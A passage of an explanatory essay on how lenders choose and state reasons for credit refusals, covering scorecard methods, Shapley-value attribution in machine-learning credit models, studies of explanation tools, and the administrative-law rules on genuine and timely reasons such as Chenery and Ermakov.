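A lender also has to decide which factors are the principal ones. Suppose Ms Reyes applies for a credit card, and the lender's scorecard gives her points for five factors:

- payment history, or how reliably she has paid her debts;
- credit use, or how much of her available credit she has borrowed;
- the age of her accounts;
- inquiries, or how often lenders have recently checked her credit report;
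- income.

More points are better for every factor, so heavy borrowing earns few points for credit use. She gets 248 points, 72 short of the 320 she needs.

The interpretation offers two methods for choosing the reasons. In each, the lender takes an average score for every factor, subtracts the applicant's score, and names the factors with the largest gaps:

gap = average points for the factor − applicant's points for the factor

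The first method uses the averages of applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark. The second uses the averages of all applicants.

| Factor | Ms Reyes | Average just above the pass mark | Gap | Average of all applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 90 | 110 | 20 | 120 | 30 |
| Credit use | 40 | 75 | **35** | 60 | 20 |
| Account age | 30 | 35 | 5 | 65 | **35** |
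| Inquiries | 28 | 45 | 17 | 40 | 12 |
| Income | 60 | 63 | 3 | 85 | 25 |
| Total | 248 | 328 | 80 | 370 | 122 |

The first method ranks credit use first, then payment history and inquiries. The second ranks account age first, then payment history and income. A lender that gives three reasons could lawfully send either notice, though the two have only payment history in common.

The results differ because account age separates Ms Reyes from the typical applicant but not from the people who only just passed, who average 35 points for it compared with her 30. Unlike her, most of them have a low level of borrowing.

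The first notice is more useful to her. If she raised her points for credit use, payment history and inquiries to the averages for applicants just above the pass mark, she would gain 35 + 20 + 17 = 72 points, exactly what she needs. She could start by paying down her cards, whereas the first reason in the second notice will improve only with time.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues for a benchmark close to the pass mark. The notice has to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, and is meant to show them where they fell short. The second method might still be more helpful to someone planning to apply to a stricter lender.

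The choice of method also affects whether a notice leaves out a principal reason. A three-reason notice under the first method can lawfully omit account age, even though it is the leading reason under the second. Under the interpretation, lenders may also use any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either method, and they do not have to tell applicants which one they used. A lender that doesn't want to mention a factor may therefore be able to find a lawful method that ranks it lower.

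It is also unclear how many reasons to give. Under the first method, the fourth largest gap is only 5 points, so a fourth reason would mostly distract Ms Reyes. Under the second, the gaps shrink steadily from 35 to 12 points, so there is no obvious cutoff.

Lenders don't have to explain how a factor counted, and that matters here too. "Credit use" might suggest to Ms Reyes that she borrows too much or that she hardly uses her cards, and some lenders might mark her down for either. Adding "too high" would tell her which one the lender meant. Leaving those words out seems to spare the lender very little work compared with the harm to an applicant who guesses wrong.

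Both methods assume that each factor has its own points. Many machine-learning models don't assign points to individual factors, so lenders need an attribution method to divide the output among the inputs before they can rank the factors.

### The separate list for credit scores

Lenders often rely on a credit report and on a score that another company calculated from it. When they do, the Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires them to disclose that they used outside information and to identify the agency that supplied the report. A lender that used a credit score must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of inquiries is one of them.

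Under the CFPB's interpretation, this list does not replace the principal reasons, which explain why the lender refused. The key factors explain only why the credit score was not higher. If a lender refuses someone with a good credit score because of a low income, the key factors might be a recent inquiry and a new account, and the applicant would learn nothing about the income requirement from them.

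A notice is also inadequate if it says only that the lender obtained and used a credit report. If the lender refused credit because the report showed missed payments, the notice has to mention the missed payments.

Fischl won on this Act as well. In the part of the letter about outside information, GMAC had marked "disclosure inapplicable". The trial judge accepted this because the report contained nothing bad about Fischl and GMAC had refused him for what was missing from it. The Fifth Circuit held that a lender must disclose its use of a report even if everything in it is favourable. This seems right, since Fischl's favourable report contained two errors, and he needed to know who had compiled it to get them corrected.

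When a lender refuses a borrower after looking at their rental history, the borrower's rights depend on how the lender got the record, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). If the record came in a consumer report, the lender must identify the company that supplied it.

A notice can therefore contain four principal reasons and five key factors. The two overlapping lists then have nine items in total, more than twice the number that the interpretation describes as helpful for the principal reasons alone. An applicant could spend a year improving a key factor that had little to do with the refusal.

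### What still binds lenders

In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular, a published statement of its view of the law, confirming that lenders that use complex algorithms owe applicants accurate reasons just as other lenders do. In a second circular, in 2023, it warned that lenders that pick reasons from the sample forms break the law if those reasons are "overly broad, vague" or otherwise fail to inform the applicant, as American Banker's *CFPB issues guidance on credit denials that use artificial intelligence* reported.

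The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents listed in its *Withdrawn Guidance*. This did not change lenders' duties. As Shanklin and colleagues point out, the withdrawals did not affect the statute or the official interpretation, and the requirement to describe the factors "actually considered or scored" has no exception for models that are hard to understand. The main point of the 2023 circular had also been in *Fischl* for forty years. But a lender unsure how the rule applies to its new model now has less guidance, and may worry less about enforcement.

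In April 2026 the CFPB made a more substantial change by removing the *effects test* from Regulation B. Under that test, a lending practice could be unlawful because it disadvantaged a protected group, even unintentionally. The new rule kept the notice requirement and the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the removal or narrowing of three protections in Regulation B, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), a press release from one of the organisations representing the plaintiffs.

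In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models when it and two other regulators issued new guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026).

On 4 November the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. The title is the Trump administration's term for AI. The framework covers credit decisions but sets no new expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Schroeder reported in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026) that examiners should not treat AI as a separate kind of risk, and that the framework is not legally binding, though banks usually follow such guidance closely. Guidance for examiners could not take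 away an applicant's right to reasons, because that right comes from the statute.

PYMNTS also reported in November that the Federal Reserve had warned about rent and employment records, which can act as proxies in unfair lending. A denial notice does little to protect applicants from this. Suppose a model relies heavily on gaps in employment, which mostly hurts women who have taken time off to raise children. The notice to each of them could accurately give "length of employment" as the reason. None of them could tell from her own notice that the factor hurts women more than men. Now that the effects test has gone, Regulation B also gives lenders less reason to check.

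### Whether the notices work

Congress had two aims when it added the requirement that lenders give reasons, according to the Senate report that the Fifth Circuit quoted. Lenders would be less likely to discriminate if they "know they must explain their decisions". Applicants would also learn where they fell short, and could correct a lender that had relied on wrong information.

There is little evidence that notices achieve either aim. Fischl's case is encouraging in one way, since he obtained his credit report the day the letter arrived, telephoned GMAC, and soon borrowed the $12,000 from a bank at a lower rate. But he did this by being persistent, despite a bad notice. The court also cited a 1980 law review article by Taylor, which reported that rejected applicants severely criticised "insufficient credit references" because it did not tell them how to qualify. This suggests that people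 want reasons they can use, but it does not show that getting such reasons makes them more likely to obtain credit later.

Researchers studying medical consent have run more than 200 trials of decision aids, but there seems to be nothing comparable for credit notices. One difficulty is that every lender has to give reasons, so researchers can't compare refused applicants who have a right to reasons with those who don't. But a lender could learn a lot by comparing the two scorecard methods, since both produce lawful notices. It could use the first method for half of its refused applicants and the second for the other half, then check a year later how many in each group had qualified for credit.

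Deterrence is even harder to measure. If lenders discriminated less after 1976, the notices may have contributed little, because the same amendments extended the Act's ban on discrimination beyond sex and marital status to race, religion, age and other characteristics. A lender that discriminates on purpose can also give an innocent reason, and as Shanklin and colleagues note, a notice can deter such discrimination only if it reflects the real grounds of the decision. An applicant who reads "length of employment" can't check whether that was the real reason, because they don't know how the lender treated anyone else. An examiner who compares hundreds of files might notice that the lender had approved white applicants with equally short employment. Any deterrent effect therefore probably depends on how often somebody makes that comparison.

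The case that notices help correct errors is stronger, even without trials, because it requires only a few applicants to recognise a mistake when they see it. But the notice has to point to the right factor. If Ms Reyes's credit report wrongly showed a large card debt, a notice that listed credit use first would give her a reason to check the report, but a three-reason notice under the second method would not mention credit use.

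## Finding the principal reasons in a machine-learning model

A lender can read its reasons directly from a scorecard like Ms Reyes's because the scorecard is *additive*, meaning that it calculates a separate amount for each factor and adds up the amounts.

In many machine-learning models, however, inputs *interact*, so the effect of one depends on another. Part of the risk then comes from the combination, and the lender has to divide that part between the inputs before it can rank them.

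### Dividing a joint effect

Suppose Mr Osei applies for a loan, and the lender calculates his risk from two facts:

risk = 2A + B + 3AB

A lender refuses anyone whose risk score is above 2.5. A recent missed payment adds 2 to the score, having borrowed most of one's available credit adds 1, and having both problems adds another 3. Mr Osei has both, so his score is 2 + 1 + 3 = 6.

The usual way to divide those 3 points comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who showed in 1953 how to share a team's winnings among its members. The lender starts with a reference applicant who has neither problem and a risk of 0. It changes one factor at a time to match Mr Osei's record and notes how much each change adds to the risk. These amounts depend on the order of the changes, so the lender averages them over every possible order.

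| Order of changes | Missed payment adds | Heavy borrowing adds |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment, then borrowing | 2 | 4 |
| Borrowing, then missed payment | 5 | 1 |
| Average | **3.5** | **2.5** |

These averages are the *Shapley values*. They add up to 6, and each factor receives its own points plus half of the joint 3. With K factors, the formula for factor k is:

share of k = Σ [ |S|! × (K − |S| − 1)! ÷ K! ] × [ v(S and k) − v(S) ]

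The sum covers every set S of the other factors, including the empty set. Here |S| is the number of factors in S, and v(S) is the amount that those factors produce together. An exclamation mark means multiplying a whole number by all the smaller positive ones, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1. The first bracket is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the factors in S come before k.

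To calculate v(S), the lender must also decide what values to give the factors outside S. *Baseline Shapley* takes them from a single reference applicant, as in Mr Osei's case. Other versions average over many people's values.

Shapley proved that his method is the only way of dividing a team's winnings that meets several conditions of fairness, one of which is that members who contribute equally receive equal shares. Those conditions make sense for teammates who each want more of the winnings. The case for applying them to a model's inputs, such as a missed payment and a card balance, is less obvious, because inputs have no interest in the size of their shares.

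### The Wells Fargo procedure

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, adapted baseline Shapley to credit notices. They worked at the US bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for the procedure. It has four steps:

1. Group inputs that measure much the same thing into a single factor.
2. Choose an approved applicant, real or hypothetical, as the reference.
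3. Use baseline Shapley to divide the difference in risk between the two applicants among the factors.
4. Rank the factors by their shares and give the largest as the principal reasons.

The researchers measure risk in *log-odds* because lenders usually fit their models on that scale. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of no default.

They demonstrated the procedure on 50,000 simulated credit card customers. A neural network predicted default from ten inputs, and the imaginary lender refused anyone whose predicted probability was above 25%. One refused applicant had a probability of 85.8%, compared with 1.6% for the reference. Three separate measures of overdue debt accounted for 31.3%, 28.9% and 16.6% of the difference, and the age of the applicant's credit history for 26.5%. A notice listing the top four inputs would therefore have given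 overdue debt as a reason three times. Once the researchers grouped the inputs, overdue debt accounted for 75.7% and credit age for 30.2%. (The percentages add up to more than 100 because the applicant's balances slightly lowered the risk.)

Grouping related inputs also avoids testing a model on impossible records. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) treats a card's balance, its limit and the proportion of the limit in use as one factor, because the third figure follows from the other two. Changing only one of them would describe a customer who could not exist, and the model's output for such a customer is of little use.

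It also saves a great deal of computing. The lender has to run the model on every combination of the two applicants' factors, which takes four runs for two factors, 1,024 for ten and about a million for twenty.

### What the ranking hides

Under this procedure, Mr Osei's notice would list "recent missed payment" and then "proportion of credit used". The model scored both factors and the notice includes both, so it seems to satisfy the legal rule. But it does not tell him that correcting either problem would have been enough. If the missed payment is a mistake and he has it removed, his risk falls from 6 to 1. If he pays down his cards instead, it falls to 2, and the lender would approve him either way. He might easily conclude from the ranking that the missed payment is the main obstacle and that he must wait for it to disappear from his record, when he could qualify as soon as he pays down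 his cards.

The choice of reference can change the reasons altogether. The lender would approve all three of the reference applicants in this table:

| Reference applicant | Reference's risk | Missed payment's share | Heavy borrowing's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has neither problem | 0 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Borrows heavily | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Has missed a payment | 2 | 0 | 4 |

A factor gets no share if Mr Osei and the reference have the same value for it. The lender could therefore give the missed payment, the borrowing, or both as reasons by choosing a different reference, without changing its model or his record.

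Sudjianto and Burakov found a similar reversal in a simulation of credit bureau records. Their applicant had recently fallen seriously behind on a debt and was using 53% of the available revolving credit, such as credit cards. When they compared the applicant with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, the late debt contributed most to the applicant's worse score. But when they used successful applicants who had more similar payment histories and used 27% of their revolving credit on average, the applicant's revolving credit use contributed most.

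The comparison with similar people is probably more useful to an applicant who cannot undo the late debt. Still, it would be strange for a lender to refuse someone who had just fallen seriously behind and not list that as the first reason.

Nair and colleagues leave the choice of reference point open. They mention a reference with the best value for every factor, one with middling values, and the nearest point at which the lender would approve the applicant. They also suggest looking for the nearest approval point that the applicant could reach by changing only certain factors, since some are easier to change than others.

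### Tests of faithfulness that disagree

Shanklin and colleagues prove that common tests of how faithful an explanation is to a model can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, so a lender may not be able to settle the matter by testing. They construct a model with four inputs whose score is 20 when all four are present. The table compares explanations that each name two of the inputs.

| Inputs named | Score with only these inputs | Score without them |
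|---|---|---|
| First and second | 1 | 6 |
| Second and third | 7 | 5 |
| Third and fourth | 6 | 1 |

A *sufficiency* test keeps only the named inputs and ranks explanations by how much of the score remains. It ranks the second and third inputs above the third and fourth, because keeping them leaves a score of 7 instead of 6. A *comprehensiveness* test removes the named inputs and ranks explanations by how far the score falls. It ranks the third and fourth inputs higher, because removing them lowers the score to 1, while removing the second and third lowers it only to 5.

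In this example, an *infidelity* test checks whether the number an explanation gives each input matches the fall in the score when that input alone is removed. The falls are 12, 3, 2 and 1, so an explanation with those numbers gets a perfect result. Its two largest numbers belong to the first and second inputs, the pair that does worst on both of the other tests.

The tests disagree because they check different claims. Someone who names two factors may mean that those factors were enough to produce the result, or that the result depended on them. Shanklin and colleagues argue that people have to decide what an explanation claims before they can test it, and that they should base this decision on the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and its purpose.

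They then apply this argument to the Wells Fargo procedure. The procedure allows a reference close to the cutoff, as they favour, but the bank's demonstration used one with a 1.6% probability of default when the cutoff was 25%.

They find less support for ranking factors by their Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and heavy borrowing together raise an applicant's log-odds by 4, though neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The short history and the borrowing each get a Shapley value of 2, so a notice with two reasons names the late payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the history or the borrowing would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If the borrowing figure was a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

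Dividing the joint effect prevents the lender from counting it twice, but a notice doesn't report shares, so double counting would not mislead its readers. The law requires lenders to disclose the actual principal reasons, but this also does not settle how to rank joint effects. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the ranking needs a justification beyond the procedure's mathematical properties.

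They don't propose a replacement, because the obvious one also fails. It would rank each factor by how much the risk would fall if the applicant corrected that factor alone. Like any test that changes one input at a time, it would give no weight to two problems if either is enough to trigger the same penalty.

Combining the two approaches might work better. A lender could rank the factors by their Shapley values and then add any factor whose correction alone would reverse the refusal. Mr Osei would then get both reasons whichever of the three references the lender used. But an applicant who only just failed might get a very long list, since almost any small improvement would have been enough.

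### How well the tools work on lending models

In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a study for the non-profit research organisation FinRegLab, Blattner and Spiess (2023) tested explanation tools on models built from real US credit records from 2009 to 2017. Two of the models were fairly simple, and one of these was a logistic regression, which is additive on the log-odds scale. The two complex models, a large neural network and an XGBoost model (which combines many small decision trees), used hundreds of inputs.

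Five companies and the research team used nine tools in all to name four inputs behind each of 3,000 refusals. Some tools used SHAP, a popular method that estimates Shapley values. Others used LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the complex model's outputs for records resembling the applicant's.

Nobody knew the true reasons for the refusals, so the researchers compared the tools with each other and with four inputs chosen at random. In one test, they looked for another applicant who closely matched the refused one on the four named inputs. If the model approved this *neighbour*, something other than those inputs must have mattered. In the other test, they changed the four inputs, generally for the better, and checked whether the model then approved the applicant. The table gives the average results for the complex models.

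| How the four inputs were chosen | Neighbours approved | Applicants approved after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest increases in risk | 4% | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 2% |

The best tools clearly found inputs that mattered, while LIME did little better than chance. The gap was smaller for the logistic regression, which approved 9% of the neighbours for the best type of SHAP tool, 18% for LIME and 27% for random inputs.

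A small choice about how to rank inputs made a big difference to the results. Two SHAP tools chose the inputs with the largest effects in either direction, and for the complex models, 15% and 24% of their neighbours were approved. Tools that rank this way can name an input that counted in the applicant's favour, which is a serious mistake in a notice of reasons for refusal. Two of the three LIME tools ranked inputs in the same way, so LIME's poor results may be partly due to the ranking.

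Even good tools often named different inputs. For the complex models, two tools of the best SHAP type each named four inputs, but on average only 1.8 of them matched. The average rose to about 2.3 when the researchers grouped inputs by what they described, because some of the mismatched inputs were near-duplicates, such as two measures of monthly balances.

The study could not test the wording of the notices, because the data provider had hidden the names of some inputs. This is a significant gap, because a lender can know why it refused someone and still send an inadequate reason, as GMAC did with Mr Fischl.

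Reasons should also stay the same when a model is retrained. A lender that trains the same kind of model twice on the same data can get slightly different models, because training usually involves some randomness. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) describes a test that trains 100 models from different random starting points and compares how SHAP ranks their inputs. But the test ranks inputs for each model as a whole, and a notice needs the ranking for one applicant. An applicant's ranking could change from model to model even if the overall ranking did not.

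### Telling applicants what to change

Instead of ranking reasons, a lender could tell applicants what would have led to a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, call this a *counterfactual explanation*. Ideally it describes the smallest change that would have produced a different result, though they think several varied examples will often be more informative. Two such explanations would give Mr Osei the information missing from the ranked notice: "We would have approved you if you had not missed a payment" and "We would have approved you if you had borrowed less of your available credit."

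Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that principal reasons are meant to show people what counted against them, while counterfactuals are meant to show them how to succeed next time. A counterfactual focused on what is easy to change could hide that the decision depended mostly on something the applicant cannot change, such as race. That would be a serious failing in a notice that Congress required partly to prevent discrimination.

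They also doubt that the advice is as practical as it looks, because changing one input can change others. An applicant told to earn more might take a better-paid job, which resets their length of employment, and be refused again. If they wait for a raise instead, their length of employment also grows, so they may need a smaller raise than the notice suggested.

Finding the "smallest" change also requires a common scale for factors measured in different units. A scale based on one lender's data might treat $5,000 of income as equal to a year in the same job, while a scale based on another's might use $10,000. Neither figure reflects how hard the change would be for a particular applicant.

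The model may also have changed by the time the applicant returns. Wachter and her co-authors would treat the advice as a promise, so that anyone who follows it gets the loan. This is fair to applicants but risky for lenders, who may have retrained the model because of a recession.

Barocas and colleagues see no easy solution to these problems. To give each applicant suitable advice, a lender would have to learn about their health, family and plans, which would invade their privacy. If the lender chooses the advice itself, it can steer people towards its most profitable loans. If it offers many options or lets applicants experiment with the model, they may learn enough to reconstruct it, which lenders will resist.

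They suggest that lenders should at least disclose how they select their reasons, and that the law might require explanations to serve the applicant's interests. They also want research on what people do after reading an explanation. Disclosing the method would take little effort, and even one sentence about the comparison group would stop applicants from assuming that the reasons reflect only facts about themselves, when they also depend on which group was chosen.

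Blattner and Spiess tested how practical such advice can be. They asked companies to find a small set of changes, ideally no more than four, that would get each of the 3,000 applicants approved within a year. For the logistic regression, the companies proposed an average of eight changes per applicant, and the model then approved 80% of applicants. The average rose to 62 changes for XGBoost, which approved 36%, and to 137 for the large neural network, which approved 27%. One company got XGBoost to approve 98% of applicants, but it proposed an average of 235 changes per applicant.

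These counts exaggerate the work involved, since paying off one card can improve many related inputs at once. But about a quarter of the changes proposed for XGBoost, and 43% of those for the neural network, were larger than any the researchers had observed over a year. Some applicants were also so far above the cutoff that an accurate notice may not be able to include a quick remedy.

### Models simple enough to read

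Some researchers would avoid these problems by not using complex models. In a 2019 article, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged developers to stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and instead use models that people can understand directly. An explanation that matched a complex model perfectly would make the model unnecessary, and any other explanation will sometimes be wrong. Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) likewise write in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that a complete explanation could replace the model. They also read US credit law as ruling out any black box whose main factors nobody can isolate. That reading seems correct, but FinRegLab's results suggest that it excludes fewer models than one might expect, because good tools can find important factors even among hundreds of inputs.

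The usual argument for complex models is that they predict better, so lenders can approve reliable borrowers whom a simpler model would refuse. Rudin answered that the difference is often small when the data are tables of meaningful inputs, as most credit data are. The Wells Fargo simulation modestly supports this. The researchers restricted one neural network so that more late payments could never lower a customer's predicted risk, and left another unrestricted. On new data, the restricted network was slightly better at separating defaulters from other customers. It scored 0.797 and the unrestricted network scored 0.787, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The restricted network was still far too complicated to read, but the restriction made its reasons more sensible without reducing accuracy.

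Blattner and Spiess warn against treating their results as an argument against complex models. They argue that giving practical advice is difficult even with simple models, because a model with few inputs leaves out many of the things people could do to become better borrowers. They did not assess the benefits of models designed to be readable, so their study cannot settle the dispute.

A readable model also doesn't guarantee clear reasons. Mr Osei's lender uses a one-line formula, but the ranking of reasons is still debatable because the formula includes an interaction. An additive model would avoid this problem, but it would misestimate the risk of some applicants if missed payments really are more dangerous when combined with heavy borrowing. Ms Reyes's scorecard was additive and still produced two different sets of reasons.

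The better argument for simple models is that people can check them. Anyone with Mr Osei's formula can work out in a minute that either correction would have been enough, and an examiner could insist that his notice include this. For a network with several hundred inputs, the examiner would have to rely on a tool like those FinRegLab tested, some of which did little better than chance.

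## Whether the stated reason must be the real one, and when it must be given

A reason is *genuine* if it actually influenced the decision-maker. It is *contemporaneous* if the decision-maker gave it with the decision or very soon afterwards. A reason can meet one requirement without the other, since a decision-maker can give a false reason in the original letter or the true one only later. People often confuse the two requirements because a reason that first appears in a lawsuit is often invented.

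The official in Ms Hale's case believed that she had a partner and said so in the letter, so the reason was genuine and on time. If the letter had mentioned only the income limit, and the official had explained the belief about a partner in a sworn statement eight months later, that reason would have been genuine but late. If the official had refused the claim to reduce a backlog and mentioned a partner only as a pretext, the reason would have been on time but not genuine. If the council's lawyer had searched the file during the lawsuit, found savings above the permitted limit and offered those as the reason, it would have been neither genuine nor on time.

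The table shows how each field generally treats these combinations. A doctor's reason here is the ground for recommending a treatment.

| Reason | Public agencies | US lenders | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine and on time | Valid if adequate | Valid if specific | Valid if the patient also receives the other material information |
| Genuine but late | Courts may accept it as clarification, but usually not as a new ground | Does not repair a bad notice | Too late, because the patient has already agreed |
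| On time but false | Usually survives, because courts rarely investigate motives | Unlawful | Unlawful if it hides an interest that might have affected the advice |
| Late and false | Rejected | Unlawful | Too late, and misleading |

### Why an agency cannot add new grounds

In 1937 the managers of the Federal Water Service Corporation, which owned utility companies, asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to approve a reorganisation. While the SEC considered successive plans, the managers paid about $328,000 for 12,407 of the company's preferred shares, which would have been worth about $1.16 million on the new company's books. The SEC accepted that they had bought the shares openly and at a fair price, but it approved the plan only if they gave up the shares for what they had paid plus 4% interest.

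In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the SEC had justified its order by saying that it was applying principles courts had laid down for people in positions of trust. The majority found that those principles included no rule against managers buying shares. The SEC then made a better argument, that managers largely control the timing of a reorganisation and that its own long experience of reorganisations justified a strict rule. The majority agreed that the SEC had the power to act on grounds like these, but held that the order could not stand because the SEC had not relied on them when it made the order.

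The majority's reasoning has five steps:

1. Congress gave the SEC, not the courts, the job of judging what is fair to investors.
2. No existing law required this order, so it could be valid only as an exercise of that judgment.
3. The SEC had not exercised that judgment. It had applied what it wrongly took to be the courts' own rule.
4. A court that upheld the order on the new argument would be making the judgment itself.
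5. The SEC therefore had to decide again.

Appeals courts are less strict with lower courts than with agencies. They will uphold a lower court's correct result even if it gave the wrong reason, because they could have reached the result themselves. They cannot do this when the result depends on a fact that only a jury may find, and the majority in *Chenery* treated the SEC like the jury. Kevin Stack's *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* (2007) points out that the Supreme Court also regularly upholds statutes on grounds that Congress never stated.

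The argument is strongest when a lawyer supplies the new reason. It is less clear what should happen when the head of the agency adopts it, as in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020). The case concerned DACA, a programme that protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children, and let them work. In September 2017 the acting secretary, Elaine Duke, ended it because the Attorney General had advised her that it was unlawful. A judge found her explanation inadequate and gave the department 90 days to produce a fuller one. Duke's successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, wrote a memorandum defending Duke's decision instead of making a new one. The memorandum repeated that DACA was unlawful and added several new justifications.

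The majority held that Nielsen could either explain Duke's original reasons more fully or make a new decision that was not limited to those reasons. Because she chose not to make a new decision, she could not add new reasons. Justice Kavanaugh dissented on this point. According to Oyez's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California*, he thought that the memorandum reasonably explained the decision and that the Court should have considered it.

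*Chenery* does not quite settle this disagreement, because Nielsen had the authority to make the judgment. The majority therefore needed further arguments and gave three: the rule makes agencies answerable to the public, reassures people that the reasons are not just convenient positions for a lawsuit, and keeps judicial review orderly. Eidelson's *Unbundling DACA and Unpacking Regents* (2020) calls the Court's reasons for refusing the later justifications sound, though he had co-written a brief for some of the challengers.

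The argument about answering to the public seems the best of the three. An official who ends a popular programme because the law leaves no choice attracts less blame than one who ends it because it is bad policy. If Nielsen wanted to rely on the policy arguments in court, it was reasonable to require her to make a decision based on them. Still, her memorandum was a public document in her own name, so the practical difference was small.

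### Reasons that come too late to use

The timing of reasons also matters to anyone deciding whether to sue. In 2010 T-Mobile applied to build a 108-foot phone tower on residential land in Roswell, Georgia. The city council voted unanimously to refuse after a hearing, and two days later the city sent T-Mobile a letter announcing the refusal without giving reasons. The city published detailed minutes of the hearing 26 days after the letter, according to Justia's *T-Mobile South, LLC v. City of Roswell* (2015). T-Mobile had 30 days from the letter to go to court, so it had four days left when the minutes were published.

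The U.S. Supreme Court (2015) held that a local authority must give written reasons for refusing permission for a cell tower. The reasons can be in a separate document, such as the minutes, if they are clear enough and the applicant can get them "essentially contemporaneously" with the refusal. The city of Roswell lost, with three justices dissenting (Willamette Law Online, *T-Mobile South, LLC v. City of Roswell*, 2015).

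Roswell's only fault was that it published the minutes too late for T-Mobile to make proper use of them, so the justices did not need to suspect that the minutes were invented. The concern in *Chenery* was different, because the SEC's new argument would have been unacceptable even if the managers had heard it the day after the order.

### Clarifying and contradicting

English courts also let public bodies explain their reasons later, within limits. In the leading case, Andrei Ermakov had moved from Greece and applied to Westminster City Council for housing. The council refused in January 1994, saying he had made himself homeless intentionally. It wrote that he had a home in Greece and that it was not satisfied anyone had harassed his family there. By June the council had admitted that this reason was inaccurate, and its principal homelessness officer had given fundamentally different reasons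 in a sworn statement. The Court of Appeal refused to consider the new reasons and quashed the decision (*R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov*, 1995, vLex).

Under *Ermakov*, a court may accept later evidence to "elucidate or, exceptionally, correct or add to" the original reasons. A later judgment, reported in Estates Gazette, describes the test as "confirmation not contradiction". Solicitors Journal's *Loud and clear* gives the example of a dispute over licensing a sexual entertainment venue, in which a judge thought it "plainly appropriate" to let the council rely on amplified reasons. The American rule is similar, since Nielsen could have expanded on Duke's reasons.

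The limits can exclude true evidence. A planning authority in Cornwall approved 25 houses, and its formal reasons treated this as consistent with a policy that allowed about 12. When the local parish council sued, the authority produced evidence that everyone on its committee had known the scheme broke the policy. The trial judge believed this evidence, but the Court of Appeal held that he should have disregarded it because it contradicted the official record (Local Government Lawyer, *When a decision maker gives retro reasons*).

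UK Human Rights Blog's *When a decision-maker gives retro-reasons* (2013) defends the seemingly odd result of a court ignoring evidence that a judge has believed. In its account, judges in these cases rarely hear witnesses in person, so the authority's version of the facts usually prevails. In return, the authority has to stand by its formal records, because a later account may be only what it wishes someone had said at the time.

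A court may therefore refuse to consider a late reason even if it is proved genuine. In *ex parte W* (1998), the judge accepted a late sworn statement, but CASCAIDr's *Northamptonshire County Council, ex parte W [1998] ELR 291 (QBD)* (2017) notes that a court would not do so automatically, even when confident that the statement gave the original reasons.

### Sending a case back for the same answer

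Justice Black, dissenting in *Chenery*, thought the Court's demand was pointless because the SEC's reasons were already clear enough and it could now "change the form of its decision" to satisfy the Court. He warned that requiring more detailed findings could slow agencies down and let judges interfere with policy while claiming only to review it.

As he predicted, the SEC reaffirmed its order in 1945 without hearing new evidence, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Chenery Corp. v. Securities & Exchange Commission*. That court set the order aside again, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it in 1947, so the managers' 1943 win did not change the outcome.

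But nobody could have been sure of this in 1943. Schuck and Elliott's study showed that agencies often change their position when courts send cases back. A court that upholds a decision because the agency would obviously repeat it is relying on a prediction, and usually on the agency's word.

A new decision can reach the same result with a more honest explanation. By the time the Court of Appeal ruled on the 25 houses in Cornwall, the planning authority had approved the same development again, this time admitting that the development broke the policy and explaining why it was justified anyway. The parish council did not get fewer houses, but the next developer who wants to exceed the limit will also have to justify doing so.

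The rule may also improve decisions that never reach a court, because an agency that cannot add reasons during a lawsuit has more need to think of them beforehand. This benefit is difficult to measure, unlike the four years the SEC and the managers spent on a second round.

### Asking officials what they really thought

Courts are much less strict about whether an agency's reason is genuine. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), lawyers questioned the Secretary of Agriculture under oath about how he studied the evidence before setting the fees of livestock traders. The Supreme Court held that he should not have had to answer, just as judges do not have to answer such questions about their judgments. *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), a case about a highway through a Memphis park, allows such questions if there is a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior".

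This restraint, which may or may not suit AI systems, exists partly out of respect for another branch of government and partly because officials usually have several motives when they make policy. A court cannot reject an adequate stated reason merely because the agency also had unstated ones, including political ones. On that principle, leaving the score out of Ms Hale's letter would not by itself make the council's stated reason invalid. A court may reject a false reason, but it is hard to prove a reason false without questioning officials.

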